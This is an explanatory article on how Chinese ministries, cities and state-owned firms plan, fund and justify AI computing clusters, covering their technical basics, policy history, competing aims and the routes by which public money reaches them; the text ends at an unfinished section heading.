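# China's state funding of computing clusters for artificial intelligence

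## What is a state-funded AI computing cluster, and who builds them in China?

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialised chips, housed together and connected by a fast network, that companies and laboratories use to build and run AI models. In the United States, private technology companies own the largest clusters. Chinese technology companies build clusters too, but ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned telecoms companies also plan, own or subsidise them. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), the country's leaders in April 2026 included a nationwide computing network among six networks to be built as basic infrastructure, along with water, electricity and logistics. "State-funded" describes all this activity only loosely, which causes much of the confusion about its size.

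### What a cluster consists of

The basic part of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many multiplications at once where an ordinary processor (a CPU) does few. Chinese sources count accelerators in "cards", after the circuit boards that carry them, hence the phrase "10,000-card cluster". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles a dataset of about 500 large systems. Its criteria for which chips to include cover features such as circuits dedicated to this kind of multiplication and memory that can feed numbers to the chip very quickly.

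A large model needs more than one chip because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes two trillion bytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. An H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 25 of them, and training needs several times more space for intermediate results.

Training, the process of building a model, requires chips to work in close coordination. Developers split the model across several chips, then run many copies of it in parallel, each on its own share of the data. At each step, every copy estimates how the model's parameters should change, and the copies usually pool these estimates before starting the next step. A large run has a great many steps, and one slow cable or failed chip can delay thousands of other chips. Builders therefore put the chips on a single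 site and spend heavily on the links between them. Pilz and colleagues include a contiguous campus in their definition of an AI supercomputer.

Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, can be spread across distant sites. Each user's question needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and a copy in Guizhou doesn't need to exchange data with a copy in Beijing. An operator can therefore put copies wherever electricity is cheap or customers are near. According to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*, the 2026–2030 telecoms plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) calls for inference capacity to go where applications need it, in a network of central hubs, regional facilities and small sites close to users.

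AI training may be becoming less dependent on a single site. Pilz and colleagues expect companies that run short of power to split training runs between locations. In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, cited tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 percent as efficient as training on a single-site cluster, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu was arguing for a national network to connect sites in this way, and his laboratory works on such networks. How well the result applies to the largest training runs depends on the size of the model and the number of cards in the tests. Until someone trains a leading model across distant sites, it is safer to assume that two 5,000-card clusters in different provinces are not equivalent to one 10,000-card cluster.

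Computing clusters also need a lot of electricity. Colossus, the cluster of the American company xAI and the largest that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which fans, chilled water or cold outside air must remove. Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a data centre consumes divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's very large facilities averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, so for every 100 units of electricity that reached the machines, another 34 went to cooling and other losses. Electricity prices vary widely by location. A China Mobile manager quoted in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing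 power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* put the price for computing centres in Inner Mongolia at about 0.33 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than half of what centres around Beijing or Shanghai pay.

### EFLOPS and numerical precision

Chinese agencies measure computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations per second, where each operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Cities often use petaflops, a unit one-thousandth as large, which they shorten to "P". Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for an energy and computing hub, sets a goal of 100,000P (100 EFLOPS) of AI computing by 2027.

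The amount of work in an operation depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues lists Colossus at 2×10^20 operations per second, or 200 EFLOPS, at 16-bit precision. That is 10^15 operations per second per chip, so a thousand such chips make 1 EFLOPS. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but quicker to multiply, and on recent accelerators halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The same thousand chips therefore deliver about 2 EFLOPS at 8 bits. Quoting a low-precision figure is not misleading in itself, since AI developers moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8 between 2019 and 2025. But comparing or adding figures at different precisions gives misleading results.

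Official definitions allow that. The glossary of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) equates 1 EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server CPUs or two million laptops, without stating the numerical precision. It also adds ordinary, AI and scientific computing into one national total, although these use different number formats. Xinhua's figure of 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity for June 2026 also omits the precision. Such totals are normally theoretical maximums as well. Even the figures from Pilz and colleagues multiply the manufacturer's theoretical peak for one chip by the number of chips, and no real job reaches that level.

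### Three kinds of facility

Chinese policy divides computing power into three categories: general computing, which runs on CPUs and serves websites and office software; "intelligent computing", the official term for capacity built for AI; and supercomputing for science. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a study of AI computing services by MIIT's research academy, CAICT, still uses these categories, although actual computing centers fit them only roughly.

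National supercomputing centres are the oldest kind. The one in Tianjin won approval in 2009, and Shenzhen, Changsha, Guangzhou, Jinan, Wuxi and others followed. They serve weather forecasting, aircraft design, drug screening and similar work, much of which needs 64-bit numbers. Their public funding is easy to see. For example, the Ministry of Science and Technology, Jiangsu Province and the city of Wuxi jointly invested in the Wuxi centre, which Tsinghua University operates. Supercomputing sites have also started to add AI hardware. The newspaper feature *织就算力一张网* (roughly, "weaving a single computing net", 2026) describes tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards at the core node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou.

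MIIT defines an intelligent computing centre as a facility that combines CPUs with accelerators and supplies the computing power, data and algorithms for developing, training and running AI models. The definition sets no minimum size, so it can cover a cluster of 10,000 cards or a modest installation in Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei with a cool climate and cheap hydropower. Lichuan's centre serves tourism, local government and satellite data, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Counts of centres vary as a result. MIIT's 2023 plan set a goal of 50 by 2025, but an analyst at a research centre affiliated with the ministry found more than 250 finished or under construction by mid-2024. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the policy non-profit SCSP, cites that count.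 Its own list of 207 mixes two of the official categories because it includes facilities with "supercomputing centre" in their description.

The remaining kind is the commercial data centre. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run computing centres alongside their telephone and internet networks. China Telecom has an AI centre in an industrial park in Tianjin. Private cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent use their clusters for their own models and rent out capacity to others. Tencent's capital spending came to 79.2 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in 2025, according to Yang (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*, an interview with the head of its cloud business. That sum covers more than AI clusters, and it was below the company's target. Tencent's president blamed the chip shortage. For a long time the company could not get the cards it wanted to buy,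 and public money is of limited help with that problem.

### Who does what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, decides in broad terms where large computing capacity should go. It launched the national computing network project in 2021, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The project concentrates large data centres in eight regions called national hubs.

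MIIT regulates the telecoms companies, sets numerical targets and publishes capacity figures. Its 2023 plan, which five other bodies signed, set a target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, with 35 percent for AI. Companies and research institutes can also apply for MIIT subsidies under its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) to develop 22 technologies, including faster links inside and between data centres.

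The National Data Administration, created in 2023 under the NDRC, is responsible for making scattered facilities work as one system. It reported, according to Global Times, that its trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025 but could allot only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of the national AI total of 1,590. Responsibilities overlap among central agencies. MIIT, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration jointly issued a roadmap for computing networks in November 2026, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

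Local governments order most of the clusters. The consultancy Sinolytics counted more than 30 cities developing AI computing centres in late 2025. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) of Sinolytics names large technology companies and state-owned firms as the leading builders. Chongqing's plan, a fair example of a city's role, orders a cluster of at least 10,000 cards as part of a joint base with Xinjiang. It makes the municipal data bureau and the local planning commission responsible for the cluster and lets companies take part on market terms. Shanghai's authorities have sought out existing capacity. *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration, 2026) invites owners of computing facilities to join the city's platform if they report their computing resources and offer them to local users.

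Regional targets set off a race to build data centres, often with little regard for power supply or demand, according to *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 is partly Beijing's attempt to regain control over where capacity is built.

Companies then build and run the clusters. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026) reports that when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026, the computing facilities he inspected belonged to leading telecoms and technology firms. Server makers also take part. A vice-president of the Henan subsidiary of Sugon, a server maker, explained to the press how the Zhengzhou node schedules its work, which suggests that the firm does more there than deliver machines. The state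 can also tell its own companies to invest. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, head of the commission that supervises the central state-owned enterprises, said these firms should be key providers of AI computing infrastructure.

### Four meanings of "state-funded"

An instruction like Zhang's requires no government spending but may still produce a very large cluster. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the RAND research institute, lists government spending as only one of five channels through which the Party-state directs industry. For computing clusters, it helps to distinguish four cases.

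In the narrowest case, a government pays for the cluster from its budget or by selling bonds, so the public bears the loss if the machines sit idle. The Wuxi supercomputing centre is an example.

Much more often, the investor is a state-owned company. China Mobile, for example, can pay for a cluster with revenue from customers' phone bills or a bank loan, and hopes to recover the money by renting out capacity. The state owns the company and may have pressed it to build, but the expense does not appear in the government budget. In official documents, Chinese officials also welcome "social capital" into computing projects. According to a translator's note on the MIIT plan, this term covers all money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned enterprises and state banks. English readers will take it to mean private investment, but a project financed wholly by "social capital"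 may have no private funding.

In a third arrangement, the cluster is privately owned and the state provides a subsidy, which often goes to the customer. Strider and SCSP describe a 10 percent rent subsidy in Shanghai for companies that train large models on computing resources in the city, which leaves the companies to pay the other 90 percent. Hangzhou announced 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) a year to help small and medium-sized firms buy computing power. Calling a whole cluster state-funded because of these subsidies would overstate the public share many times over.

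Finally, a government may include a cluster in its plans or totals without funding it. Xinhua reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia and invested a combined total of more than 200 billion yuan ($29 billion). Their location in an official hub does not make that investment public funding.

The cases can overlap, as when a state operator rents capacity to developers who pay with city vouchers. Reports in English also mix them up. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), a paper on energy and AI policy, says China "has directly invested" over $6.1 billion in the eight national computing clusters by mid-2024 and attracted more than four times as much in additional funding. The title of the Chinese report behind the first figure refers only to direct investment of more than 43.5 billion yuan in the clusters.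 That description would equally fit money from a provincial budget, a state operator or a private cloud company, though most readers of the paper would take the sum for state spending.

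## Why does the Chinese government fund computing clusters, and how have its reasons changed?

For years the Chinese government paid for large computers mainly to serve science. AI became its main reason only in the 2020s. In between, it started "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme about electricity and regional development that still shapes where the largest state-planned sites are located. Later documents added new aims, including Chinese chips, cheap computing for small firms and national security, without dropping any of the old ones. By late 2026 officials expected a single national network to serve all these aims, although some of them conflict.

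### From science to cheap electricity

The national supercomputing centres, starting with Tianjin in 2009, grew out of science policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, had prioritised research and development in its 2006 long-term science plan. AI entered the plans about ten years later. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a history of China's data centre policy for a defence institute in Tallinn, traces the change through official documents. The 2016 five-year plan called for national data centres. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. Its plan mentions computation 64 times and calls for dedicated AI supercomputing centres.

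Eastern Data, Western Computing began with a different problem, the uneven spread of demand and resources across China. Most of the country's internet users and technology companies are in the east, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has wind, sunshine, cold air and space. As Hanso points out, the government had already built three huge systems in the 2000s to even out such differences. One carries water from south to north, and the other two carry electricity and gas from west to east. Data centres offered another way to use western power, because an operator can put computers near a wind farm and send them data through optical fibre instead of sending the electricity more than a thousand kilometres.

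Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province, started a pilot in September 2020. In July 2021 a ministerial action plan set a national capacity target and three goals for new data centres: a power usage effectiveness below 1.3, 60 percent of rack space in use, and a latency (the time a signal takes to cross the network) below 20 milliseconds. On 17 February 2022 the government ordered the construction of eight hubs and ten clusters. In this programme a "cluster" is a zone for many data centres within one of the hub regions, which is much larger than one group of linked accelerators.

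| Hub | Cluster zones | Main instruction in MIIT's 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Build to serve regional development |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Build to serve regional development |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Build to serve regional development |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Build to serve regional development |
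| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Make better use of facilities and work with the east |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Make better use of facilities and work with the east |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Make better use of facilities and work with the east |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Make better use of facilities and work with the east |

None of the 2021 goals that Hanso lists concerns who makes the chips. The programme also launched eight months before the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022. The American controls therefore can't explain why the programme began, though they explain much of what officials have added to it since.

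### The turn to AI

The government gave AI a larger place in its computing plans in October 2023, when MIIT and five other bodies issued an action plan for computing infrastructure. They told planners to build AI centres in the western hubs and in places that already had a base in AI, and to raise AI's share of capacity gradually. Their stated reason was broadly economic, that computing would modernise industry, support research, and improve public services and government. The intended users included factories, hospitals, schools, banks and power grids, and they listed the metaverse among promising new uses.

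The ministries had also noticed signs of waste, and wanted stricter justification for new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. They set tighter limits on network delay than those of 2021 for users who need fast responses, allowing at most 1 millisecond between important facilities within a city and 5 milliseconds between those in a hub. They also asked local governments to supply affordable computing to small firms and research institutes.

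By the mid-2020s, officials worried as much about connecting computing sites as about building them. In August 2025 the State Council asked for better links and better matching of supply with demand, as part of its "AI+" policy to spread AI through the economy. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a study of how to link computing facilities by MIIT's research academy, CAICT, describes capacity that is hard to find, move and use well. MIIT's action plan for interconnection, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for most publicly available computing in the country to work to common standards by 2028.

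### The decisions of 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, kept the hubs but let other regions build moderate capacity where users need quick responses. The People's Daily article *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the underlying problem as getting resources in different regions to work together and making them available on demand. The plan also backs government purchases of computing services, calls for hardware and software under Chinese control, and promises lower costs for small firms. It commits officials to study the case for "ultra-large" AI clusters but does not order their construction.

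In April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground urban pipes and logistics. *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a Xinhua feature on the network, says the decision raised computing from a supporting facility for one industry to infrastructure on a par with water and electricity. The decision did not include a promise to pay for the whole network. At a briefing on 18 June, the NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building it, while the NDRC would coordinate and guide, as Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported. Li also acknowledged obstacles to coordinating computing with the power grid, including in planning, construction and pricing, and said that the technology for monitoring and scheduling computing still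 needed a breakthrough.

On 9 October, the Party Central Committee and the State Council issued *关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), general guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth that comes from technology and higher productivity. The guidelines call for a national computing network in one clause, together with a national blockchain network. In the same paragraph, the two bodies also tell officials to carry out Eastern Data, Western Computing, and in the next they call for an efficient supply of computing, algorithms and data for AI. Neither paragraph sets a capacity, a site or a budget. English coverage can make the computing network seem like the main subject. Ginger River, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy texts, for example, describes the document as guidelines calling for an integrated national computing network.

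Under the guidelines, officials whose blind investment causes major losses will be held accountable, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). For computing, this warning may matter more than the clause about the network. A week later Xi Jinping visited a computing site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and also warned against disorderly expansion. He called the network an important decision of the Party's central leadership and asked for the remaining projects to finish on schedule, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported. So in late 2026 local officials had instructions to keep building but risked being held responsible for major losses.

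Later that month the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatisation published its own plan to 2030. According to Yesky's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*, the plan is to build the computing network faster while also developing high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them.

The three-ministry plan of 26 November is mainly about telecoms. Its Chinese title, according to the business outlet Yicai (2026), refers to building the next-generation communications network, and much of it concerns 6G, satellites and optical fibre. But its computing provisions are more specific than those of the October guidelines. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks, Eyes 6G Rollout* (2026) lists support for clusters of more than 10,000 cards, which companies should develop "in an orderly manner", and links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between the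 hubs and the places that need computing. According to Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*, MIIT's stated reason is that building "moderately ahead of demand" will help China seize the opportunities of digital industry.

### Computing as a public utility

Officials now justify the network most often by comparing it to water and electricity. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, says in Xinhua's feature that using computing should be as convenient as using electricity. Local governments and companies built their facilities separately and to different standards, which left what the feature calls "islands" of computing. By this reasoning, if everyone needs computing and no single company has a reason to connect all the facilities, the state should connect them, as it did with the electricity grid.

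The comparison works less well for the computers themselves. Electricity from any power station can run the same appliance, but a program written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's until someone adapts it. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that matching each type of work to suitable computing and storage is a very complex optimisation problem, and that distance between data and computers adds to the complexity. Water mains last for decades, while accelerators may be out of date in about five years, so a government that builds too early can't count on demand catching up while the equipment is still current.

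The usual case for publicly funding utilities is that a town needs only one set of pipes, whereas computing has many competing suppliers. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, a company that rents out computing, argued in the same newspaper that customers should combine capacity from rival clouds themselves, since they care most about cost, and that the state's infrastructure should underpin that market. He also said that the annual rent for a long-distance link, which could once exceed 1 million yuan ($147,000), had fallen to 200,000–300,000 yuan ($29,000–44,000). The utility argument is therefore a good case for public spending on fibre, common standards and a scheduling platform, but a weaker one for public ownership of chips, which private companies already buy in large numbers when they can get them.

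### Western power for eastern users

One reason to build computing centres inland is that electricity is cheaper there than on the eastern coast. In the desert near Zhongwei in Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar plant supplies a computing park through four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager quoted in Xinhua's feature estimated that the site saves 100 million yuan ($15 million) a year on electricity compared with the eastern coast. Inner Mongolia's climate lets operators cool with outside air for nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua. China's computing centres used nearly as much electricity in 2025 as two Three Gorges dams generate in a year, so the location of new ones affects the whole power system.

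Electricity, though, is a fairly small part of the cost of an AI cluster. The American cluster Colossus draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Power in Inner Mongolia is at least 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper than around Beijing, which would save about 4,300 yuan ($640) per chip each year. If a chip costs $25,000 and lasts five years, its purchase price comes to $5,000 a year. Cheap power is therefore a good reason to choose a western site only if the site will be busy, because leaving the chips idle for an extra eighth of the time would cancel the saving.

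The NDRC also hopes that data centres will use wind and solar power that the grid can't absorb. But solar output stops at night, and an owner who has paid for thousands of accelerators wants them to run around the clock, so the site needs storage, a grid connection or jobs that can wait. The climate benefit is also uncertain. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University objected in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan that the plan lets clean electricity cover new demand but does little to displace coal. If data centres take up the new wind and solar power, less remains to replace coal plants elsewhere. Water is another limit in dry regions. In Ulanqab, Xi asked planners to coordinate computing with water as well as power.

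Remote sites also slow responses to users. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 5 milliseconds each way, and real cables and switches add more. Chinese operators have kept these delays low. By the end of 2025 every province could reach the eight hubs within 20 milliseconds, according to Science and Technology Daily, and the fastest hub, Chengdu–Chongqing, had a latency of 12.4 milliseconds to the other nodes, according to Huanqiu, a news site. A person who asks a chatbot a question won't notice either delay. But a program that queries a database in Beijing a hundred times in sequence spends four seconds waiting if each message takes 20 milliseconds each way. Even one 20-millisecond delay may be too long for controlling factory machines.

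Companies have taken this into account when choosing where to build. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and meet the capital's real-time needs, Xinhua reported in October 2026. Langfang is outside Zhangjiakou, the official cluster zone for the Beijing region. Chongqing, by contrast, plans to use computing far away in Xinjiang, although it has a cluster zone of its own. Xinjiang is not one of the eight hubs, and the city's plan describes the future cluster there as a low-cost "token factory" (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process). The November plan's mix of hubs, regional facilities and sites near users is a sensible way to deal with delay, but it means that the original goal of moving work west applies mainly to training, storage and other tasks that can wait.

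### Chinese chips and guaranteed customers

Chip independence became a more prominent aim as American export controls tightened. Officials want clusters that run on Chinese hardware and software because a country that relies on imported chips for its AI industry can lose its supply suddenly. In October 2018, Xi presided over a Politburo study session on AI that called for its "healthy development". Another session, in the spring of 2025, was about sovereignty over AI hardware and software, according to Hanso. The November plan covers breakthroughs in high-end chips and key software, and their large-scale adoption.

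Public clusters can also give Chinese chipmakers their first large orders. Designing an advanced chip is expensive, and large orders spread that cost over more chips. They also bring in programmers who find faults and write the missing software, which makes the next chip easier to sell. The evidence that the government funds clusters for this purpose is indirect. Under the October guidelines, officials are to apply the policy for "first sets" and "first batches", which supports early purchases of new Chinese equipment, but the instruction covers equipment in general. The supercomputing network's core node in Zhengzhou has tens of thousands of Chinese cards, the kind of order that would help a chipmaker, but this doesn't show that its builders chose the cards mainly for that reason.

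Chinese chips can be slower than foreign ones. If a domestic card does half as much work per second as a foreign one, a job that takes 1,000 foreign cards a month needs either 2,000 domestic cards or two months. Doubling the cards means more cables, more chances of failure and, unless each card draws half the power, a larger electricity bill. A start-up that rents such a cluster also pays programmers to adapt its software. The policy therefore shifts some of the cost of building a chip industry onto the AI developers the clusters are meant to help. Guaranteed orders can also reduce the pressure on a chipmaker to catch up. These drawbacks may be acceptable if foreign supplies stop, but they are hard to justify for a developer who could have used a better chip in the meantime.

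Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, proposes getting around the conflict by joining many weaker sites with very good networks, which he calls "winning through strength in numbers". In his article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, translated by Ginger River, he concedes that China is still catching up in advanced chips under a foreign blockade and can't copy what he calls the West's chip-led model.

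Ordinary networks aren't good enough for this, Liu explains, because they lose some of the packets into which they split data. In the experiments he cites, losing more than 0.5 percent of packets halves a traditional network's transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 percent reduces it almost to zero. The November plan includes technology to deal with packet loss, such as lossless, low-delay transmission and a method that lets one machine read another's memory directly over long distances.

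Training one model at distant sites can be slow even if the link between them works perfectly. If copies of a model with a trillion parameters run in two provinces and exchange an estimated change for every parameter at 16 bits each, they must send two trillion bytes, which takes 40 seconds on a link of 400 gigabits per second. A training step on a large cluster often takes less time than that. The developers could rent several links, compress the data or exchange it less often, and researchers are working on all of these methods. Liu's approach is therefore plausible, particularly for work that needs little coordination between sites. But a network helps only when some chips are idle, and companies such as Tencent have complained that they couldn't buy enough chips.

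### Small firms and economic growth

Officials have promised cheap computing to small firms since at least the 2023 plan. A new company can't afford its own cluster and may need many chips for only a few weeks. Xie Chunhua, an entrepreneur at a centre for one-person companies in Yichang, said in Xinhua's feature that the centre lets tenants apply for computing as they need it and helps them get city and provincial vouchers, which cut costs substantially. Huanqiu describes a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing that uses the national supercomputing network, and a biology laboratory in Zhengzhou where the network could cut the time for antibody calculations from a month to a week.

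These examples support public access more than they support giant clusters. A one-person software company needs only a small share of a machine, and a voucher for a commercial cloud could serve it just as well. The laboratory's case is stronger because its work mixes scientific simulation with AI models, and few commercial suppliers may offer both. Officials also want the clusters to charge low prices while companies run them on market terms. An operator that has to recover the cost of its chips can do both only if it keeps the chips busy or someone else pays the difference.

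The clusters are meant to bring economic growth through their construction as well as their use. Xinhua's feature cites an unattributed estimate that direct investment in the network will reach on the order of a trillion yuan ($147 billion) and create about a million jobs. Some of that benefit is doubtful, because data centres need many workers during construction but few afterwards, and money spent on foreign chips supports foreign manufacturers. The lasting gain has to come from companies that produce more because they have computing. The October guidelines likewise treat a large rise in productivity as the main sign of progress.

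Building ahead of demand is risky, but it prevents a shortage if demand grows as fast as MIIT expects. In March 2026, AI models in China processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier. But that growth doesn't guarantee that customers will want a particular city's chips. A local government that counts investment as an achievement in itself can cite future demand to justify almost any project, which may be why the October guidelines threaten to hold officials liable for losses.

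### Security and defence

Liu makes the most explicit security argument. He writes, in Ginger River's translation, that computing is a matter of national security because an inefficient supply would hold back the AI industry, advanced manufacturing and even national defence. He thinks China needs a network it can build and control by itself to protect its "digital sovereignty". *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the article on the day of Xi's visit to Ulanqab, so the argument had official approval, but it was still one scientist's argument rather than a military plan.

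There is little evidence that the armed forces use the clusters. Hanso writes that AI increasingly supports joint operations on the battlefield, and suggests that the armed forces may be among the users of the western data centres. Hanso's source for this is a discussion on a Chinese military website of how generative AI could be used in combat, which doesn't show that any of the clusters does military work. The civilian uses Hanso describes are much more modest, and include a system in Changsha that monitors the hygiene of rice noodle stalls and a city government in Gansu that runs the AI model DeepSeek for its public services.

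Security can also mean that services survive an attack or a disaster. The 2023 plan set a goal of backing up all core and important data in key industries, and the November plan aims for networks that keep working when parts of them are damaged. The hub layout helps because a copy of the data in Guizhou would survive a flood in Shanghai. But it also concentrates capacity in ten zones and, if the national scheduling platform succeeds, will put much of it under one control system. Central control is more efficient, but a cyberattack on that system could affect users throughout the country unless sites can also operate on their own.

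### Which aim dominates

Outside analysts disagree about which of these aims matters most. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the five-year plan mainly as an effort to get more out of the chips China already has. She thinks chip development has become an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. She thinks the state can still reduce waste, though, by sending work to underused centres, stopping ill-considered local projects and moving organisations from their own scattered servers to large clouds. She cites CAICT data that put cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States.

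Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute sees the plan as "more security-driven" than its predecessor, with computing clusters as one part of a complete Chinese system of chips, software, data and applications. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics also stresses self-reliance. He finds that American and Chinese plans both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and differ most in the role they give to the state.

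The analysts disagree partly because Schaefer focuses on the plan's passages on computing, while Triolo and Chorzempa consider the whole plan. The computing passages deal largely with location, leasing, scheduling and use, whereas chips and technological independence take up more space in the plan as a whole. Schaefer's account of the computing passages is convincing, but export controls can't fully explain the concern with efficiency, because the 2021 action plan set a goal for the use of rack space more than a year before the controls. The controls gave companies more reason to avoid waste, since a company that leaves an advanced chip idle can no longer be sure of buying another.

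The history also suggests that chip independence was not the original purpose of the clusters. Cheap power and regional balance came first, and they explain the location of the hubs better than officials' later statements about security do. Chip independence has more influence on the equipment inside them. The government's priorities will be easier to judge when a state-owned operator can choose between a faster foreign chip and a slower Chinese one, or between a half-empty western site and a new one near Beijing.

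## By what routes does state money reach the clusters?

Public money reaches China's computing clusters through bonds, grants, loans, equity investments and subsidies for customers' computing bills. Large projects often combine several. The mix matters most when a centre fails to find customers. A city that borrowed must still repay the debt, a state operator earns less, and a ministry that gave a grant loses only the grant money.

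| Route | Who chooses the projects | Who receives the money | What the recipient repays | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-long special treasury bonds | Central government | National and local projects | Depends on the project; the state repays bondholders in any case | Central budget |
| Central budget grants | NDRC | Local governments and companies | Nothing | Central budget |
| Local government special bonds | Cities propose, provinces issue | Mostly city-owned companies | Principal and interest, from project income | Local budget |
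| State investment funds | Fund managers under state owners | Companies that sell shares to the fund | Nothing on a fixed date | The fund's public investors |
| State bank loans | The bank | The centre's owner | Principal and interest | The owner, then the bank |
| State operators' own budgets | The operator, guided by national plans | The operator's own centres | Any money it borrowed | The operator and its shareholders |
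| Computing vouchers | City or province | Customers | Nothing | Local budget |

### Treasury bonds and central grants

Central government money comes mainly from ultra-long special treasury bonds and the investment part of the ordinary budget. The Ministry of Finance sells the bonds to pay for purposes the central government names. Because buyers lend to the state itself, it must repay them even if a data centre funded by the bonds stands empty. The NDRC distributes the budget's investment money among projects, much of it as grants.

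For 2026, the credit-rating agency Dagong International (2026) lists 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) of ultra-long bonds and 755 billion yuan ($111 billion) of central budget investment. Computing could receive at most these sums, and probably far less, because they also have to cover urban construction, national strategic projects and new industries of every kind.

Some of this money goes into the national network. Hanso, citing the National Data Administration, writes that central funds and ultra-long bonds finance the construction of national data infrastructure. That term covers data platforms and communication links as well as computers, so the statement doesn't show that treasury bonds have paid for accelerators. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, officials meant to fund a draft plan of about 2 trillion yuan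 mainly with sovereign debt and state investment funds, and to add bank loans and private capital. The sources said the talks were at an early stage and the details could change.

In public the NDRC has emphasised private money. Its spokesman Jiang Yi told reporters on 31 July 2026 that investment in the computing network would create enormous room for private investors (Liu, 2026, *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). His description is compatible with the draft plan if treasury money pays for fibre, power connections and a few large sites while companies pay for the rest. But taxpayers would carry most of the risk under the draft plan, whereas shareholders would carry a good part of it under Jiang's description.

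Long-term bonds suit substations and fibre routes better than accelerators. If the state buys accelerators with a twenty-year bond and replaces them after five years, taxpayers keep paying interest on the bond for another fifteen.

### Local government special bonds

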